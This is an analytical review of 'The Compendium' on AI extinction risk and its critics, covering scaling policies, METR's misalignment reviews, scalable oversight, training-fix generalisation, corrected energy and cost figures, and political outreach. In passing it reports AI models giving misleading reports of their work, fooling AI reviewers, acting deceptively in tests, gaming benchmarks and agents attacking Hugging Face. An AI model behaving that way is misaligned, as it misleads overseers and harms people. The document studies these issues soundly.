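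This is close to what The Compendium warned about. The policy also achieved more than The Compendium allowed for. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and the company put the stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. California, New York and the EU have since begun requiring developers to publish such frameworks.

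The critic and the authors also disagreed about whether people would recognise when a model had reached a threshold. The Compendium predicts that people will argue about it, because they keep redefining "real AI" as something machines cannot yet do. The critic thought this was less convincing because governments had taken AI seriously since ChatGPT. Thresholds did become contested, but mainly because the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Even a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

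The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

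### Whether outsiders can check the companies

METR's reviews also test the co-option charge, since METR works closely with the companies it evaluates. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They tended to agree, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and they did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

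A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such reviews could not restrain the company, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had. Gyges was responding to Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

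METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public counts against the idea that the company controls METR's conclusions. Gyges's point about authority still holds, because METR can publish a worrying finding but cannot make Anthropic stop. The Compendium would be more defensible if it said that safety work depends on the companies' consent, rather than using the word "co-opted", which suggests that the people doing the work have changed sides.

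### Interpretability and scalable oversight

The Compendium covers each of Anthropic's main research programmes in a few lines. It says mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model functions by examining its internal parts, "can then be used to advance and race even faster". It calls scalable oversight "another term for whack-a-mole approaches", in which developers train away one visible fault after another, and says this work helps Anthropic sell chatbots.

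The critic thought neither claim was well argued, and could not see how interpretability would speed up the race unless it helped companies win trust they did not deserve. The dismissal is also odd given the authors' history. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* reports that interpretability was a particular focus of Conjecture's early research, before the company moved to cognitive emulation.

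The Compendium's description of scalable oversight is wrong. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that when a person can read what an AI did and see whether it was bad, developers can correct it and try again. When the AI is smarter than its overseers, the faults may be too subtle for them to catch. Scalable oversight tries to keep human supervision working in that situation, so it addresses the weakness that The Compendium's authors attribute to it. They could still object that it won't work, or that developers will use it only to train away whatever it finds. Their point about revenue has some merit, since Anthropic itself says that alignment techniques are often economically valuable, but a technique can make money and also make a system safer.

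The Compendium's more serious argument is that people supervising advanced AI research would resemble "a group of preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins" and would need years to verify any single breakthrough. One commenter instead pictured smart scientists reviewing the work of somewhat smarter ones. The reviewers could read the others' thinking as it happened and test them in a very wide range of extreme situations.

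The two pictures differ mostly in how fast AI improves. If each generation is only a little better than the last, people have time to study it and can use AI they already trust to help check the next one. If AI surpasses all human science within weeks or months, as the authors think possible, the preschoolers are the better comparison. The commenter suspected that the safety chapter assumed a sudden jump without saying so, and thought such a jump possible but far from certain. The chapter-by-chapter critic agreed that human understanding would be a bottleneck for automated research, and added that this could leave safety work badly short of people when it mattered most. The authors did not reply to either point.

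Gradual progress also doesn't guarantee good supervision. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models whose reports on very hard tasks are often extremely misleading, although the author had not seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way. AI reviewers were surprisingly easy to fool, and much more likely to miss cheating if they hadn't been told to look for it. These systems are far less capable than a million Einsteins, so the commenter's plan has a problem even when the gap in ability is modest.

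### Whether training fixes generalise

Another reader challenged The Compendium's whack-a-mole argument that training teaches a system not to show bad behaviour but leaves the cause in place. The reader asked, "Based on what?" and said that in practice models seemed to carry good behaviour over to new situations.

A researcher replied with three papers, one of them their own, on chatbots turned into agents, which act by using tools such as a web browser. A chatbot that refused to explain how to do something harmful would often do it when given the tools. The sceptical reader accepted that this looked bad for OpenAI's GPT-4o but pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused in 85% of cases. Models that reasoned more also did better, which suggested that the weaker ones had not understood the consequences of their actions. The researcher conceded that some smarter models did better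 but said the remaining gap was worrying.

The papers weaken the sceptical reader's claim but don't prove The Compendium's. They tested whether a model obeys a harmful request, while the extinction argument is about a model doing harm that nobody asked for. The reader drew this distinction, and no one in the thread offered evidence about unrequested harm.

Later evidence is also mixed. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic reports that Claude found training fixes for ten categories of alignment failure, each measured by public benchmarks, without making the models less capable. If every fix simply moved the fault elsewhere, we would expect worse results. But The Compendium's authors would also predict higher scores from systems that learn to look good in tests, so a better check is how the retrained models behave in situations that no benchmark covers.

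### Whether a warning shot would lead to coordination

Last, The Compendium criticizes the reactive approach for wrongly assuming that a "warning shot", a frightening but survivable event, will make companies and governments act together. The critic had never seen anyone state this assumption, and noted that AI companies had discussed the risks with the US government without any such event.

Anthropic has since described something very similar. It had hoped that by the time models reached the higher capability levels, the world "would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help put safeguards in place. It was counting more on evidence of dangerous abilities than on an accident, but it expected the same response. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that government action had been slow and that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

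An actual accident might have more effect. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House study how a crisis could lead to global coordination. They argue that crises tend to use existing mechanisms and seldom produce new ones, so governments should prepare draft treaties and diplomatic channels beforehand. This supports The Compendium's case against simply waiting, but not the idea that warnings are useless.

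OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 a warning shot. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Within days Anthropic offered to collaborate, though it criticised the suggested way of measuring ability. The order of events doesn't show that the attack prompted the proposal, and companies have so far only discussed it. Leahy had set a harder test in 2024, saying that the head of an AI company who really wanted to end the race would ask the US president to stop everyone.

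## Checking its facts, tone and advice

The Compendium's intended readers have to take its figures on trust. Commenters checked some of them and found several mistakes, mostly in the chapter on the state of AI.

### Electricity

The Compendium names power supply as the most likely obstacle to further AI progress. It says that data centres training modern AIs use up to the annual electricity consumption of 1,000 average US households. One commenter found this far too low. An average household uses 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, or a steady 1.23 kilowatts. A Memphis data centre owned by the AI company xAI, with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, draws about 150 megawatts, as much as roughly 121,000 households.

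The Compendium's sentence confuses power, the rate at which equipment uses electricity, with energy, the total it uses over a period. The 16,000 chips that trained Meta's Llama-3-405B drew about 24 megawatts, as much as 19,000 households. But at that rate the training would have taken only about ten weeks, so it used as much energy as 3,800 households use in a year.

The commenter reached 3,800 households by estimating the energy used per operation. An H100, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses about 1,500 watts and performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 3.75 × 10^-12 joules per operation. Training Llama-3-405B took about 4 × 10^25 operations, or about 41 million kilowatt-hours. The commenter could get close to 1,000 households only by switching to the original GPT-4, which took half as many operations, and counting only the energy used by the chips.

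The relevant number for an argument about obstacles is 121,000, because a grid has to supply a data centre's full power for as long as it runs. That number may be slightly low, because the commenter assumed that the chips use 47% of a site's electricity, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts their share at about 40%. One of the authors replied that they would check the maths and, if the commenter was right, change both the numbers and the reasoning in the next minor version.

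The correction makes power look like a bigger obstacle than The Compendium suggested, but companies have since found a lot of it. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, 200 times that of the Memphis site. Household comparisons are imprecise even when nobody confuses the units. The Decoder's *AI data centers could soon consume as much electricity as one-third* equates 46 gigawatts of planned capacity with 44 million US households, while the commenter's average would give about 37 million, so the authors would have been safer giving megawatts.

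### Training costs and sources

A footnote in The Compendium exaggerates how fast AI is getting cheaper. It says that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $43,000 to train in 2019, and that a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) now costs $20. A commenter pointed out that the $43,000 was apparently for the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and now costs about $250 to train.

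In a like-for-like comparison, the cost fell about 170-fold in five years, not 2,150-fold. One of the authors agreed that they had mixed up the sizes, promised to fix the footnote in the next minor update, and said the point still stood. It does, since a 170-fold fall means that the cost dropped by almost two thirds every year.

The Compendium also repeats an estimate by the investor Paul Graham that the price of training for a given performance fell 100-fold in each of the previous two years. The chapter-by-chapter critic calculated that, at that rate, if GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, a developer could train its equal for $10,000 by March 2025. The critic doubted this, with good reason. At Graham's rate, the cost of training GPT-2 would have fallen as far in about 13 months as it actually did in five years. The authors did not respond.

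The only comment on the EA Forum post by Leahy and colleagues also went unanswered. It is about a footnote that gives a "cost of training per 1m tokens" (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model processes). That cost depends on the size of the model and the efficiency of the chips, so the figure means little unless the reader knows both. The commenter strongly suspected that the authors had meant something else.

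The Compendium says that the first cluster of 100,000 chips would go online later in 2024. A commenter replied that xAI had had one since September and Microsoft probably since May. The news article that The Compendium cites mentions that two other companies had already publicised their own clusters, so the authors could have caught the error by rereading the article. They did not reply to this comment either.

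The other correction is more serious, because it concerns what other people believed. The Compendium says people contest dangerous AI abilities as they appear, and cites doubts about reports that OpenAI's model o1 was deceptive. According to one commenter, the doubters objected that the testers had induced the deception to find out what o1 could do, so the result was weak evidence of how it would behave unprompted. That is an ordinary objection to an experiment and doesn't mean anyone changed their criteria after AI had met them. An author answered that a handful of people had raised the same point, and that they would reread the literature and probably change the wording.

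The mistakes look more like the result of haste than of slant, because they do not all favour the authors' case. The claims about households and the first cluster understate how far the AI build-out had gone, while the claims about cost overstate how fast prices were falling.

### The tone of the prologue

The prologue refers to "machines of hateful competition". One commenter suggested replacing "hateful" with "indifferent", since indifference is more likely and would be enough to cause extinction. The commenter also disliked the line "If you do nothing, evil triumphs", which follows the saying about good people doing nothing. The commenter thought readers might take the line as accusing AI developers of wanting to cause harm, decide that the authors did not understand the situation, and stop reading. The suggested replacement was "our story gets a bad ending".

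One of the authors replied that the adversarial tone was "an explicit choice", that the rest of the document contrasts with it, and that they were waiting to see whether it really put people off. This is a better defence of "evil" than of "hateful", which describes the machines, even though malice plays no part in the extinction argument. "Evil" is a judgement about people that the authors may stand by, although it is hard to square with their own account of utopists who believe they are building a better world.

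Meme Machine made the opposite complaint, arguing that anyone who pursues a goal regardless of the harm to others is malevolent. Armed bank robbers want money and have no wish to hurt people, but nobody would call them "non-hostile but misaligned". Meme Machine thought it dishonest to use such language to avoid comparison with Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, while describing much the same thing. The distinction would make no difference to the victims, but it matters for prevention, because if only malice were dangerous, developers could relax once they had built an AI that showed none.

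Another commenter wanted the introduction to admit early how crazy the claim sounds. When this commenter raised the subject with relatives and with friends outside effective altruism, they almost always assumed that AGI would be much like a person and cooperative by default, so they wanted some special reason why it would kill everyone. The commenter wanted a sign in the introduction that the authors understood this disbelief and would come back to it, but did not expect a full answer there.

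An author replied that this kind of hedging makes writers sound "far more uncertain and defensive than you really want to". But the commenter had not asked for hedging, since a writer can admit that a claim sounds crazy and still state it with complete confidence. Promising an explanation would also have obliged the authors to supply one, and the most common complaint was already that the argument for extinction was thin.

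ControlAI, which Miotti runs, responds to disbelief by appealing to authority. Its front page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with the headline "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The headline gives newcomers a reason to take the claim seriously before they hear any argument for it, but it won't satisfy anyone who asks why the experts think so.

One commenter also found the title grandiose, and said the same of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay about approaching AGI. This is mostly a matter of taste. Meme Machine mentioned that Aschenbrenner's essay had reached a fairly large audience, so a grand title evidently doesn't keep readers away.

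### Evolution and creationist readers

The introduction begins, "A few million years ago, something very strange happened." A commenter read this as leading into the point that tripling the size of a chimpanzee's brain more than triples the animal's impact on the world. The commenter argued that the authors could make that point without the sentence, and that keeping it would probably turn away about 40% of Americans and any politicians who need their goodwill.

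One reader objected to choosing arguments for their popularity. The reader argued that evolution is true, and that people are right to dismiss arguments unrelated to why the speaker believes the conclusion. If many campaigners use such arguments, the reader said, the public learns to distrust all of them. The reader also thought that creationists could follow the evolution comparison, since it relies mostly on logic rather than the fossil record.

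The reader's main opponent agreed that writers should use only true premises, but thought they could still choose the ones their audience will accept, because there are enough good arguments about AGI to leave some out and still have a sound case. The opponent added that people receive a hundred important-sounding messages a week and will not translate one written for somebody else. Reviewers and commentators in their own community will translate it for them, and may get it wrong.

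Neither side cited research on how creationists react to such openings, and the opponent admitted having no solid idea whether they would dismiss the message. The only first-hand evidence came from a former creationist, who thought removing evolution would achieve little because most religious conservatives deny that human extinction is possible and strongly resist documents that present a new worldview. This person thought other organisations could reach them better. The campaign group PauseAI US had begun working with religious organisations.

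If that is right, the original commenter overestimated the harm one sentence could do, since many readers it might offend would reject the conclusion anyway. Still, a plain comparison of brains would serve the same purpose.

### What the document asks readers to do

A commenter named Akash liked that The Compendium lists specific actions. People sometimes told Akash that they knew the companies' safety policies were not enough but could not think of an alternative. But Akash found it odd to call AI the most important issue in the world, say that nearly everyone is approaching it wrongly, and then advise readers "to post on Twitter and talk to your friends".

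This advice suits a newcomer with a few hours to spare much better than a safety researcher, and Akash asked whether someone should really leave a prestigious job to follow it. Akash suggested more ambitious examples, such as Bengio, AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, who had recently had far more impact through public communication and policy work than through their research. Akash also knew of about ten less senior people who had left technical work to help policymakers understand AI.

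One of the authors replied that, at the last minute, they had cut a section on how civic action, communication and coordination would add up to preventing extinction, because they had not managed to explain it well enough before their deadline. The author said the advice was meant mainly for people new to AI safety, and thought version 2 should suggest more big projects and could discuss the people Akash had named. Akash had also asked about taking government jobs. The author thought this was "good and necessary", with some caveats, but expected the co-authors to see it differently.

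The authors concede in their reply that version 1 did not explain how readers' actions could lead to the outcome they want. In a similar criticism, the chapter-by-chapter critic thought the world would need a great deal of time to solve alignment and said that The Compendium does little to settle whether humanity can get that time.

ControlAI (2026) has since published a version of the missing explanation of how talking to a legislator is supposed to help. It argues that governments will not accept the sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence until politicians and the public understand the danger, so campaigners have to inform them first. Informed countries could then pass national bans and form a coalition that uses inspections and sanctions, as countries do against the spread of nuclear weapons. The plan may fail at any of these stages.

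### Whether the message reaches anyone new

Meme Machine predicted that The Compendium would earn praise from people who already agreed with it and persuade nobody else. Meme Machine argued that the public ignores alignment because it finds the subject uncompelling, not because it lacks information, so a better-written document would change nothing. Meme Machine also warned that an unfriendly reader could read the governance chapter as "a manifesto for world domination", written by a movement with no political power.

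There is little direct evidence about The Compendium's readers. The clearest example of its use outside AI circles is *Timeline of the AGI Movement*, from an initiative that plans courses on AI for Buddhist communities and teachers. The initiative relied on The Compendium for the history of the AGI race, but this does not show that it accepts the claim that AGI will cause extinction.

The wider claim, that the case cannot win over outsiders, is easier to check, because ControlAI has been presenting that case to politicians since late 2024. ControlAI says many lawmakers had never heard of the risk before the meeting and left supporting the campaign. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries. ControlAI lists among its British supporters the former AI minister Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds.

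*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) compares the British campaign with eight others. By 5 May 2026, about three full-time staff who started with no contacts in Parliament had won 125 supporters. About 48% of the politicians they met who were not already supporters became supporters. The writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they invited ControlAI to comment on their draft.

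| Campaign | What it wanted | Supporters | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 members of the UK and devolved parliaments | 16 months |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A binding national climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |

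lgonza places ControlAI at or near the top for speed, but the totals count different things. Of ControlAI's 125 supporters, 93 sit at Westminster, and only about half of those are MPs. That works out at roughly 35 MPs a year, against 87 for the People's Pledge. However, the People's Pledge was campaigning for something that most of the public already wanted, while extinction from AI was new to almost everyone in Parliament.

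The British statement also calls for much less than The Compendium does. It says superintelligence would compromise national and global security and calls for binding regulation, but not an end to the AGI race. In Canada, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* does call for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. Its supporters include the senators Colin Deacon and Kim Pate and the MPs of the Bloc Québécois.

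The campaign's ideas have also been written into bills. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence, though such bills very rarely become law. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes bills with the same aim in Britain and the United States.

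Meme Machine was therefore wrong to say that the case for extinction risk cannot persuade people outside the movement. The evidence better supports the doubt about political power. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

The present evidence does not show that The Compendium contributed to any of this success. ControlAI attributes its results to meeting politicians directly, and neither it nor lgonza mentions the document. The record also supports Akash's complaint that the advice was too modest. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates won only five to ten supporters. About three people working full time won most of the rest.
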